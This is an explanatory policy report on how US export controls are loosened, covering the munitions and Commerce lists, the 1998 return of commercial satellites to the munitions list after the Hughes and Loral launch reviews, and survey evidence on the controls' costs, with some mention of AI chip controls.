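# Rollbacks of US technology export controls: satellites, encryption and the Export Control Reform Initiative, and what they imply for AI chips and models

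## How US export controls work and who can change them

US export controls are laws and regulations that require companies and people to get the federal government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to other countries. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which are civilian products with military applications, such as machine tools, radars and advanced computer chips.

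The US government has several times loosened export controls on technology it had treated as sensitive. It relaxed controls on encryption products in stages between 1996 and 2000. In 2014 it returned commercial satellites to a less restrictive list, fifteen years after they were added to the munitions list, and between 2009 and 2016 it rewrote large parts of its control lists. Each of these was a rollback, meaning a legal change that removes or narrows a licence requirement. Since 2022 the same system has restricted exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI), so the earlier rollbacks are relevant to how the government might loosen those controls.

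*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces the modern system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. Congress passed the first comprehensive peacetime law in 1949. Most controls now fall under two statutes, the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 for military items and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for dual-use ones. Through both, Congress has delegated its constitutional power over foreign commerce to the executive branch, so officials can change much of the system without a vote.

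### The two lists

The US Munitions List (USML) covers defence articles, meaning weapons, military equipment, many of their parts, and related technical data. Under a regulation reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, the State Department decides what belongs on the list, with the Department of Defense's agreement. State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls issues licences under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Some products are listed by name, while others fall under catch-all entries for parts "specially designed" for a listed article. A company unsure where its product belongs can ask the Directorate for a ruling under the procedure in *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes* of the ITAR, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. The Directorate consults Defense and Commerce before it answers.

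The Commerce Control List (CCL) covers dual-use goods and less sensitive military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The list has ten categories, each with five product groups, and every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. Nearly every American product not on the list is classified as EAR99. These products are still "subject to the EAR", which means only that BIS has jurisdiction over them, and most ship without a licence.

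BIS reviews export licence applications with other departments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, BIS must act on an application or refer it to State, Defense or Energy within nine days. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and the process, including any dispute between them, should end within 90 days. For munitions licences, which State handles, a 2008 presidential directive set a 60-day target, with exceptions for national security.

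The interagency check is weaker in practice than on paper. Officials from the reviewing departments told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) also reports that the part of BIS that reviews licences and writes rules had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, although its work on China and Russia had grown and it had taken over controls on many firearms from State in 2020. Moving items to Commerce therefore adds work to an office whose size has barely changed.

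### One product, two sets of consequences

A small American company that makes a navigation sensor on the munitions list must register with the Directorate and pay a yearly fee, even if it never sells abroad. It also needs approval for almost every export, because the requirement applies to the sensor itself, regardless of the buyer or use. The exemptions, notably for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, are narrow.

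If the sensor is on the Commerce list, whether the company needs a licence depends largely on the destination. The company looks up the reasons for control in the sensor's ECCN and checks them against a chart of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 742* sets out these reasons. The stricter of the two main national security columns requires a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The milder column also exempts a longer list of partner countries. Other entries require a licence for only a handful of countries.

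Even where the chart shows a licence requirement, the company may be able to use a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without an individual licence if the sale meets published conditions. Exceptions cover temporary exports, sales to certain governments and shipments to close partners, among others. If none fits, the company applies for a licence, and reviewers consider the quantity, the buyer, the intended use and whether comparable goods are freely available abroad. This last factor, called foreign availability, is a formal part of the review for national security items. For most destinations, the policy is to approve unless there is a significant risk of diversion to a country of concern such as China or Russia.

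The lists also differ in how far controls on a part extend once a foreign manufacturer has built it into something else. Under the ITAR, a defence article stays controlled even when it is built into a product that is not itself on the munitions list. Exporters call this the see-through rule, because regulators look through the finished product to the part inside. A German firm that puts one munitions-list sensor into a civilian aircraft needs the State Department's permission to sell that aircraft to Brazil, however little the sensor cost.

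Commerce instead disregards small amounts of American content under its *de minimis* rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, sets the thresholds. For most destinations, a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. For Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the limit is 10%. A German firm could sell a $100,000 instrument with $20,000 of controlled American parts to Brazil without asking BIS, but the same instrument would be subject to the EAR if it went to Cuba.

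The calculation depends on the destination. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, US parts that would need no licence for the final destination generally do not count. But any amount of "600 series" content (military items that the 2009–2016 reform moved to the Commerce list) or of listed spacecraft parts brings a foreign product under the EAR if it is going to an arms-embargoed country. BIS's foreign direct product rules also cover certain goods made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in plants whose essential equipment derives from it, even if the goods contain no US parts.

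Arms-embargoed countries face the strictest controls. State lists them in section 126.1 of the ITAR, and its policy is to deny munitions licences for them, with limited exceptions for some. The usual exemptions do not apply. Commerce has a parallel list, Country Group D:5, which includes China. If the two lists differ, State's prevails, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the country tables.

For an ordinary dual-use product, the choice of list can decide whether a sale to China is possible. BIS's general policy is to approve exports there of items controlled for national security reasons if they are for civilian buyers and uses, and to presume denial if an item would make a material contribution to weapons systems. Stricter rules govern some technologies. The choice matters much less for former munitions, because BIS reviews 600 series exports to embargoed countries under State's embargo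 policy and denies applications to send listed spacecraft items to China.

### Transfer and decontrol

Moving an item between lists can therefore greatly change sales to allies but have little effect on sales to adversaries. A *transfer* moves an item from the munitions list to the Commerce list, where it may still need a licence. *Decontrol* removes the licence requirement for some or all destinations.

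Firearm suppressors are a current example of a transfer. The State Department (2026) removed suppressors for non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms from the munitions list, effective November 20, 2026, after finding that they "no longer provide a critical military or intelligence advantage" (quoted in Defence Connect's *US announces military-to-commercial regulatory changes for firearm suppressors, silencers, mufflers*). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added them to its own list in a matching rule. Exporters still need a licence for certain shipments, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Streamlines Export Controls for Sound Suppressors* (2026).

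BIS can require a licence even for an item that is not on its control list, including one that has been removed, if the buyer is on a restricted list or the item is going to a prohibited use, such as a weapons programme.

### What counts as an export

Part 734 treats anything sent or transmitted out of the United States, including electronically, as an export. It also covers "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. A release can be a conversation, an email or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled source code to a colleague who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence, BIS treats that as an export to India. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. State applies a similar rule to technical data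 on munitions, but it considers every citizenship the person has held, while BIS considers only the most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

Publishing unclassified technology or software takes it outside the EAR if the public can get it without restrictions on further distribution, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The results of fundamental research are also outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them, but not if the laboratory decides to keep them proprietary. BIS still controls some published encryption software unless it meets extra conditions, and it also controls published files that a 3D printer can turn directly into a firearm. The ITAR have their own exclusion for information in the "public domain".

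Under the exclusion, the owner of any controlled knowledge or software can remove it from the licensing system by publishing it, unless the government writes an exception to the exclusion.

### Forms of control, from easiest to hardest to undo

How quickly a control can be removed depends largely on the legal act that created it. The act that requires the least procedure is an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells a named company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, destination or use. BIS does not have to publish the letter or consult anyone outside the government. For the foreign direct product rules, a deputy assistant secretary can authorise the notice, and can give it orally if a written version follows within two working days.

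BIS can withdraw such a letter by sending another. In May 2025 it told several makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called this use of the letters novel because they covered every Chinese customer, whereas such letters had traditionally named specific entities. BIS rescinded the restrictions on July 2, after a trade deal with Beijing. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) quotes one recipient, Cadence, as saying the change was "effective immediately". Cadence had been subject to the requirement for 40 days. Withdrawing a letter does not change the published rules, which the company must still follow.

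An agency rule takes more work, since BIS must draft it, clear it with other departments and publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. But the 2018 Act lets BIS skip the advance notice and public comment required of most federal regulators. BIS often issues "interim final rules", which take effect before the public comments on them, and it can undo a rule in the same way. In the autumn of 2025, it suspended a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies about six weeks after publishing it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) moved the end of the suspension to January 10, 2027, and the rule will then return unless BIS acts again.

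Announcing that a rule will not be enforced is faster still, but it leaves exporters at legal risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did this in May 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and models. A month later, an export adviser told a Commerce advisory committee that she would still advise clients to follow the published text (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025). BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

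The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also grant more licences without removing a licence requirement. It changed its review policy for some AI chips bound for China in January 2026, five weeks after President Donald Trump announced that the sales would go ahead, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). This is not strictly a rollback, but a company that gets its licence may notice little difference.

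The agency that issues a rule does not always control it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule and directed its release. Because such a rule needs no vote in Congress, it can change as soon as the White House changes its position.

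Congress has a small role in removing items from the munitions list. Under section 38(f) of the Arms Export Control Act, the President must notify the foreign affairs committees of the House and Senate and then wait 30 days before removing an item. The notice must describe the controls that will apply to the item after removal, so State and Commerce have to settle them before the notice goes to Congress. The committees have no formal veto, and Congress would have to pass a law to block a removal over the President's objection. State can add an item to the list without giving this notice.

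The 30 days are a small part of the time a transfer takes. State published the suppressor rule in July 2026 to support an April 2025 executive order, and set it to take effect 120 days later.

When Congress writes a control into a statute, officials cannot repeal it by rule. They can use any waivers the statute provides, but ending the control requires a new act, with the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can also return the decision to the President, as it eventually did for satellites. Congress often passes export provisions as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law, as it did with the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. A failed attempt may therefore mean waiting another year.

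Export controls can continue after the statute behind them expires. The previous dual-use law lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and using their emergency economic powers. The 2018 Act has no expiry date.

Multilateral commitments are the slowest to change, because other governments have to agree. The most important here is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 to succeed the Cold War committee that coordinated Western embargoes on the Soviet bloc. Its members, which include Russia but not China, keep common lists of munitions and dual-use goods. They amend the lists by consensus, normally once a year, so a single member can block a deletion. Most items that BIS controls for national security reasons come from these lists.

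Wassenaar is not a treaty, though, and each member issues its own licences. According to the Congressional Research Service, the members agree on what to control, while the United States decides which destinations require a licence. BIS can therefore drop the requirement for a friendly country by rule and stay within the arrangement. It could even remove a Wassenaar-listed item from the US control list. The obstacle would be diplomatic, since the United States would be abandoning a commitment it expects others to keep. The United States has less discretion over United Nations arms embargoes. The ITAR prohibit the munitions exports these embargoes cover for as long as the Security Council keeps the sanctions in force, and the United States cannot lift them alone, although it can veto a proposal to do so.

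## How commercial satellites were put on the munitions list by law

Congress put commercial satellites on the munitions list in a defence act that President Bill Clinton signed on October 17, 1998. Until then the executive branch had decided which list they belonged on, and it had moved them towards the Commerce list in 1992 and again in 1996. Congress acted after news reports that two American manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had helped Chinese engineers work out why a rocket had crashed.

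### The transfers of 1992 and 1996

American satellite makers turned to Chinese rockets because American ones were scarce. In the 1980s the government planned to launch almost everything on the space shuttle, and manufacturers cut production of other rockets. After the shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, satellite owners faced long waits and American launch prices two to four times those of Russia or China, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique of the committee's congressional inquiry.

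Sending a satellite abroad for launch is an export, even though the satellite leaves the launching country within weeks. President Ronald Reagan agreed in 1988 to let China launch American-built satellites. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, Congress banned these launches but let the President waive the ban in the national interest. Companies needed a waiver as well as an export licence, whichever department issued the licence.

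In November 1990, when communications satellites were on the munitions list, President George H. W. Bush ordered dual-use items removed from it unless their removal would jeopardise significant national security interests. The order was meant to bring the US list into line with the one Western allies used, which treated these satellites as dual-use goods. According to GAO's September 1998 testimony to the Senate, State transferred some communications satellites to Commerce in October 1992, after a 16-month review. State kept any satellite with one of nine militarily sensitive characteristics, such as resistance to jamming or crosslinks, which pass signals directly between satellites. It also kept parts and ground equipment, although a Commerce licence could cover those needed for a particular launch.

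The industry wanted the remaining satellites moved to Commerce as well. When the United States imposed missile sanctions on China in 1993, State stopped approving satellites for launch there, while satellites under Commerce's control could still be launched. Manufacturers also preferred Commerce's published deadlines. In October 1995, after an interagency technical study, the Secretary of State refused a full transfer and offered only to reduce the range of satellites State controlled. Commerce appealed to the White House. In March 1996 Clinton transferred all commercial communications satellites to Commerce, and the two departments published the rules in October and November.

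Defense and State won some concessions. Commerce agreed to require licences for sensitive satellites to all destinations, and to let five agencies decide applications by majority vote. But a satellite maker with a Commerce licence no longer needed a separate State agreement for basic technical discussions with the launch company. Those agreements had let the Defense Department examine in advance what engineers planned to share. GAO found that neither Commerce nor State had ever refused a licence for a satellite launch, so the conditions attached to licences were important.

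Defense Department monitors were one of the main safeguards, but the 1992 transfer left a gap in their coverage. The department monitored only launches that State had licensed, so it missed three launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996, according to *China*, a 2003 chronology by the Congressional Research Service. The government extended monitoring to Commerce-licensed satellites after late 1996, well before Congress changed the law.

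### The accident reviews

On January 26, 1995, a Chinese Long March 2E rocket carrying Apstar 2, a Hughes satellite, failed 51 seconds after lift-off. The official explanation, FlightGlobal reported that year, was that winter wind shear had either damaged the fairing (the shell around the satellite) or set off a resonance where the satellite joined the rocket. Insurers found this unsatisfactory. Hughes blamed the fairing, as it had after losing another satellite on the same type of rocket in 1992.

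Hughes engineers worked closely with the rocket's designers from February to August 1995. The Defense Department later concluded, in an assessment summarised by CRS, that the engineers had shown the Chinese side how to correct its "oversimplified" mathematical models. These included the coupled loads analysis, which calculates the forces that a rocket and its satellite exert on each other in flight. A Commerce licensing officer had cleared the Hughes report for release without consulting State or Defense. He later explained that he had thought the fairing was part of the satellite. It was part of the rocket, and State still controlled any help with rockets.

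The Loral case began on February 15, 1996, when the first Long March 3B crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after lift-off with the Intelsat 708 satellite on board. Chinese officials reported six deaths, though other estimates ran to about 100. Chinese engineers traced the failure to the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that senses the rocket's orientation and motion. Insurers then refused to cover another launch without an independent review. China's launch company asked a Loral vice-president, Wah Lim, to chair one, and engineers from Loral, Hughes and European firms joined him.

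The reviewers met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing in April and May. The reviewers pointed out that the inner-frame theory did not fit all the measurements the rocket had radioed back, and suggested that another part, the follow-up frame, might have failed. On May 10 a Loral employee faxed their preliminary report to China without a licence. As Johnston and colleagues recount, Chinese engineers began investigating the follow-up frame about ten days later and confirmed in October that it had failed. Loral admitted that it had broken its own policy by sending the report before consulting State, but maintained that it had conveyed no significant technology.

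The 1996 transfer to Commerce did not cause the Loral episode, because State had licensed Intelsat 708 and the new rules came out months after the fax. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* made this point at the time, but later accounts have been less clear. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, for example, says Commerce approved the analysis of both failures, when it had approved only the 1995 Hughes report. The Hughes case gave critics of Commerce better evidence, because a Commerce official made a mistake in it after the first, partial transfer. Even so, the rules already required State's permission for what Hughes did.

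### Why a more reliable rocket can matter for missiles

China developed its Long March rockets alongside its ballistic missiles. According to CRS, the CSS-4 intercontinental missile also served as the booster for the Long March 2, 3 and 4 series. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) compared space rockets and missiles across eleven categories of technology for a Senate subcommittee. It found that six were the same, including engines and propellants, four were similar, including guidance, and one, the warhead, was unique to missiles.

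Reliability matters most to a country with few missiles. China then had about twenty that could reach the United States. If their reliability had risen from 70% to 85%, for example, the number expected to work would have risen from about 14 to 17. The reviews could have improved reliability without revealing any missile part, because an engineer who learns a stricter way to trace a fault in one guidance system can use it on another. An interagency team that examined the Loral case in 1998 was most concerned about this exposure to Western diagnostic methods.

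Officials disagreed about how much harm had resulted. The CIA found no proliferation concern in 1996, but a Defense Department agency concluded in May 1997 that "United States national security has been harmed". Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said in 1998 that any transfers had improved Chinese missiles "only incrementally". John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists argued that Long March rockets are longer than the missiles, flex more and carry bulkier nose cones, so the rockets and missiles face different stresses.

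China reported 27 successful space launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. This record is consistent with useful American help, but China had also tightened its own design reviews, testing and quality control after the crashes. Successful satellite launches also do not measure the reliability of missiles.

### Congress acted before the inquiry reported

In April 1998 *The New York Times* revealed that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Clinton had waived the Tiananmen ban for another Loral satellite, Chinasat-8, that February, although the department had warned that a waiver could damage any prosecution. Loral's chairman, Bernard Schwartz, had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. A Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision.

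The House of Representatives set up a select committee in June under Christopher Cox, a Republican from California. While the committee was still gathering evidence, Congress added satellite provisions to the defence bill. The House had initially wanted to ban all satellite exports to China, and Commerce officials had warned of a veto. The White House accepted the bill after House and Senate negotiators replaced the ban with a milder condition. Before any export of missile equipment or technology to China, the President would have to certify that the export would not harm the American launch industry or measurably improve China's missile or launch capabilities.

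Johnston and colleagues object that Congress held no hearings on the provision itself, which members of the Cox committee had promoted. Congress had, however, held hearings on satellite exports that summer and autumn, including the one at which GAO testified a month before the signing. In his *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act* (October 17, 1998), Clinton called the change of jurisdiction unnecessary and asked Congress for "remedial legislation" before the change took effect on March 15, 1999, the Arms Control Association reported. Congress did not pass any such legislation in time.

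The Cox committee approved its classified report on December 30, 1998, more than ten weeks after Clinton signed the act. It published a declassified version on May 25, 1999, two months after satellites went back on the munitions list. The law therefore cannot have been a response to the published Cox Report, though people often assume it was.

### The clause that removed the President's choice

Under Section 1513 of the Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999 (Public Law 105-261), all satellites and related items on the Commerce list "shall be transferred to the United States Munitions List", "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

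The clause that stopped the President from moving satellites off the munitions list mattered more than the listing itself. Satellites had been munitions before 1992, and the President had been able to move them when he thought the reasons for control had weakened. If State had put them back by rule in 1998, a later administration could have transferred them again by rule, after the usual notice to Congress. Under section 1513 it could not do so even if State, Defense and Commerce all agreed. The section has no expiry date, presidential waiver or technical threshold, whereas State's 1992 rule had at least distinguished satellites with military features from those without. If foreign companies began selling an equivalent satellite, officials could approve licences for the American one more readily, but only Congress could allow its return to the Commerce list.

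Supporters of the provision believed that the administration had put trade ahead of security, so they had little reason to trust the President with the choice of list. At the start of the act's satellite provisions, Congress declared that business interests "must not be placed above" national security. GAO had testified that Commerce's system was designed to give more weight to commercial interests and so implicitly accepted greater security risks.

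### The Cox Report, its critics and the settlements

The Cox committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China missile design information and know-how without the required licences. It judged that this information had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. It also judged that the Long March 3B guidance system could be adapted for a new road-mobile intercontinental missile. By then the committee had widened its inquiry to nuclear espionage, and those allegations drew much of the public attention.

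Lewis Franklin, who wrote the Stanford critique's chapter on missiles, had spent his career in missile intelligence and had been a vice-president of TRW, a space and defence contractor. He called the guidance claim overly speculative, because a solid-fuel missile accelerates harder than a space rocket and has to survive being driven along roads. On the Hughes case, he noted that the committee itself had admitted ballistic missiles were unlikely to use such a fairing. He thought Chinese engineers might well have found the guidance fault themselves, since they had considered the follow-up frame earlier, but he accepted the interagency team's view that the review may have helped them find it sooner.

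Franklin also complained more broadly that the committee presumed the worst where it lacked evidence. The committee had found no witness to confirm that controlled technology had leaked at Chinese launch sites, but it warned against inferring that none had. Some of the evidence was classified, as the Stanford group acknowledged, so outsiders could not fully test either position. The group also conceded that seeing a rigorous fault analysis might help China design future missiles. The public evidence supports the finding that the companies gave unlicensed help, which probably sped up the diagnosis of the Loral crash. It does not establish that any deployed Chinese missile became more reliable as a result.

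The companies settled with State years later, according to CRS:

| Company | Settlement | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | June 2000, $13 million | Over a 1994 assessment of a Chinese kick motor, which pushes a satellite into its final orbit |
| Loral | January 2002, $20 million | A $14 million fine and at least $6 million for compliance, with no admission of the charges |
| Hughes and Boeing | March 2003, $32 million | $20 million in payments and $12 million in compliance spending, after State had alleged 123 violations |

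Boeing had bought the Hughes satellite business in 2000. The two companies acknowledged that the offences were serious and expressed regret for not obtaining licences. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without bringing charges. All this conduct predated the 1998 act, so State was enforcing rules that already existed. State noted in its 1999 rule that the ITAR had long required a licence for launch failure investigations.

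### What changed for a satellite maker

Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) gave up its authority in *Removal of Commercial Communications Satellites and Related Items* (1999), keeping only the licences it had already issued and applications filed by March 14. The State Department set out the new requirements in *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999).

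Congress had defined "related items" as a short list, including satellite fuel, test equipment, replacement parts and the adapters that join a satellite to its rocket. But State's rule covered every specially designed spacecraft component, along with scientific and research satellites. The only exception was the International Space Station, which stayed with Commerce. State also classed manufacturing data for all spacecraft as "significant military equipment", a stricter category, even when the satellite itself was not in that category.

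The move to the munitions list affected conversations as well as hardware. Under the 1996 rules, a company's Commerce licence allowed it to tell a launch provider its satellite's mass, dimensions, electrical connections and similar facts. After the move, the State Department controlled all such launch data "without exception". An engineer could need approval even to discuss published information if the discussion helped a foreign company with a controlled item.

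For a launch on a Russian rocket, for instance, an American manufacturer had to:

- agree a technology control plan with the Defense Department and an encryption plan with the National Security Agency;
- tell Defense in advance of every meeting with the foreign parties, and certify within 30 days of the launch that it had done so;
- pay for Defense monitors, whose remit ran from design discussions to the return of equipment after the launch;
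- obtain separate approval before giving technical data to insurers;
- obtain separate approval, with further monitoring, before joining any investigation of a failed launch.

The last two requirements responded directly to the Loral case, in which insurers had demanded the review. *Public Law 106-65, National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2000, Section 1404* then required the Defense Department to help prepare the technology control plan, which the department had previously only approved.

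The new licensing system also covered allied customers, who had played no part in the affair. Congress had exempted launches in NATO countries and other major allies, or by their nationals, from the special controls in section 1514, such as monitoring. Johnston and colleagues complained that State treated allies like everyone else, contrary to the legislation. The act's wording supports State's position on the basic licence requirement, because section 1513 put satellites on the munitions list for every destination and the exemption applies only to section 1514. But State went beyond the act by reserving the right to impose the special controls on allied launches and by including no allied exception in its monitoring rule for failure investigations.

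A French or Canadian operator buying an American satellite therefore had to wait for a munitions licence, even if a European rocket would launch it. The see-through rule also brought European-built satellites under State's control if they contained a munitions-list part. Allied governments treated commercial communications satellites as dual-use goods. Franklin expected annual licence numbers to rise from a few dozen to perhaps thousands. His starting figure looks low, since Commerce had approved 112 satellite licences in fiscal year 1999 before the transfer, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

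Universities faced the same rules for research satellites. Stanford withdrew from one international project rather than register with the State Department as a munitions exporter, while the University of California, Berkeley, decided to register. The American Institute of Physics reported in 2001 that House appropriators were asking, for the second year in a row, that the problem be resolved.

Moving satellites to the munitions list affected China less than the sanctions already in force. Each launch there still needed a presidential waiver, and as of October 2003 no president had issued one since the waiver for Chinasat-8 in February 1998. Allied buyers had faced no such ban, so the munitions licence was a new obstacle for them. By 2000, European and other allied companies and governments were telling the Commerce Department that slow licensing was hindering joint space projects and creating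 a bias against American suppliers.

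## What the satellite controls cost and how strong the evidence is

American companies told the government that the satellite controls cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in sales a year. Over the same period, the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell by a third. There is good evidence that the controls cost companies money, especially small suppliers, but much weaker evidence that they caused most of the fall in market share. No study measured how much the controls helped American security.

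### What companies reported

The most influential evidence came from a survey of space companies in early 2007. The Air Force Research Laboratory led the study for a Defense Department council on the space industry, and BIS collected the data, using its legal power to require answers. It sent the survey to 274 companies and business units and received 202 responses: 40 from prime contractors (which sell satellites, launches or satellite services), 82 from makers of major subsystems, and 80 from suppliers of simpler parts and materials.

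According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), these companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost sales between 2003 and 2006 to munitions licensing, or about $588 million a year. That was roughly 1% of their total revenue, but *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) points out that most of their customers were American and that the losses came to about 17% of their foreign sales.

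Delay hurt these sales more than refusals did, since State denied only about 1% of the companies' licence applications. A US satellite maker needed a technical assistance agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. A European competitor could start those discussions at once.

Compliance cost the whole industry about $49 million a year, around 0.1% of its revenue, but the burden was heavier for small companies. These costs equalled about 1% of foreign sales for prime contractors and nearly 8% for suppliers of simpler parts. Some of the spending had little to do with sensitive technology. The entrepreneur Robert Bigelow complained that his company had to post two guards around the clock at a Russian launch site to watch an aluminium stand that looked like a coffee table when turned upside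 down.

The lost-sales figure could be too low or too high. It leaves out contracts that companies never pursued, and 16% of respondents said they had decided not to apply for licences in future. But competitors may have counted the same contract twice, according to a staff briefing in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Impacts of U.S. Export Control Policies on Science and Technology Activities* (2009). If two American companies lost the same order to a French rival, both could report its full value. The figure also depends on each company's view of why a customer went elsewhere, and these companies stood to gain from looser controls.

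BIS ran a much larger survey in 2012 and 2013 for the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites. Of the 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations that responded, 995 had used the export control system for space products or services. In BIS's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 35% of those 995 reported losing a total of $988 million to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012.

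The range is wide because respondents chose from a list of dollar bands, and BIS added up the bottoms and tops of the bands they chose. Most of the reported losses were small, with 226 respondents putting theirs below $2 million. Two respondents each reported losses above $100 million, and together they account for at least a fifth of the lower total. The annual figure, $247 million to $500 million, is lower than the 2007 figure even though far more organisations took part in this survey. The two surveys' methods differ too much to show whether losses fell.

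The second survey shows more clearly how the controls changed companies' behavior. BIS counted 336 respondents that had avoided exporting products covered by the ITAR, and 128 that blamed export controls for helping to create foreign competitors. Only 19 had moved production or research abroad. One company turned down a Canadian satellite-industry supplier's order for magnets because it found the rules too hard to interpret, although the customer had said the parts were not controlled. Some respondents also confused the two control systems. When BIS asked why they avoided exports under Commerce's rules, 27 mentioned the ITAR.

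BIS published these results in February 2014, more than a year after Congress voted to allow satellites to be removed from the munitions list. When it voted, Congress had the 2007 survey, the work of two expert panels and a 2012 report from the Defense and State Departments.

### What the expert panels added

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, convened a working group in 2007. According to CSIS's *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base* (2008), the group's co-chairs were Tom Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive; William Ballhaus of the Aerospace Corporation; and Pierre Chao of CSIS. In *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (2009), Chao told Congress that the members included people with Defense and State Department backgrounds and executives from satellite and component companies, and that all of them supported the findings.

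The CSIS group used data and analysis from the 2007 survey, so its conclusions do not independently confirm the survey's. One of the group's members came from the Aerospace Industries Association, which then endorsed the group's report as "quantifiable evidence" that the controls had weakened the industry. The survey, the report and the endorsement all relied on the same company responses.

The group contributed a security argument against the controls. Congress had declared in 1998 that security came before business, so a complaint about lost sales was not enough. Chao explained that military, intelligence, civil and commercial satellites all depend on the same suppliers. If those suppliers lost foreign customers, the government alone would have to keep them in business. The group recommended taking commercial communications satellites off the munitions list but keeping critical components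 on it.

The National Research Council's *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) is often grouped with these studies, but it reviewed dual-use export controls and visa rules in general and did not survey satellite companies. Former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and Stanford president John Hennessy led its committee. When the House Committee on Science and Technology asked about satellites, Claude Canizares, an MIT physicist who served on the report's committee, replied that the report "did not focus on this issue". He gave examples of harm to research, including a French graduate student who waited 18 months for permission to download data about Mars. But he acknowledged that nobody had systematically studied how the rules on sharing controlled knowledge with foreigners affected universities.

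The Scowcroft committee proposed a general test under which the government would restrict unclassified technology only if the United States and its allies had a lasting military advantage in it and could keep it from adversaries, and if the costs were proportionate to the benefit. Any control the United States maintained alone would lapse unless officials found each year that removing it would pose a substantial risk. Controls on ordinary communications satellites would have had trouble passing this test, because European companies already sold comparable satellites.

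### How far the US market share fell

Critics of the controls often cited a fall in the US market share from 63% to about 42%. That fall is based on one of three measures in the 2007 study, and the other two show a different starting point or a smaller drop.

| What the US share counts | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites, both commercial and government | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
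| Number of commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The revenue figures come from the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, and the launch figures from the Federal Aviation Administration. The revenue share includes government satellites, so a large order from the US military raises it even if American companies sell nothing abroad. The share also counts a satellite's price in the year of launch, which Hoffner notes is often at least three years after the customer ordered it.

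The launch shares count each satellite once, whatever its size or price. This inflates the US share in the late 1990s, when American companies supplied most of the small satellites for phone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar. The last row of the table leaves these out by counting only geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. On that measure, the US share fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19.

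In *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, the Aerospace Industries Association, an industry lobbying group, reported a drop from 73% to 27%, far steeper than any of the three measures in the table.

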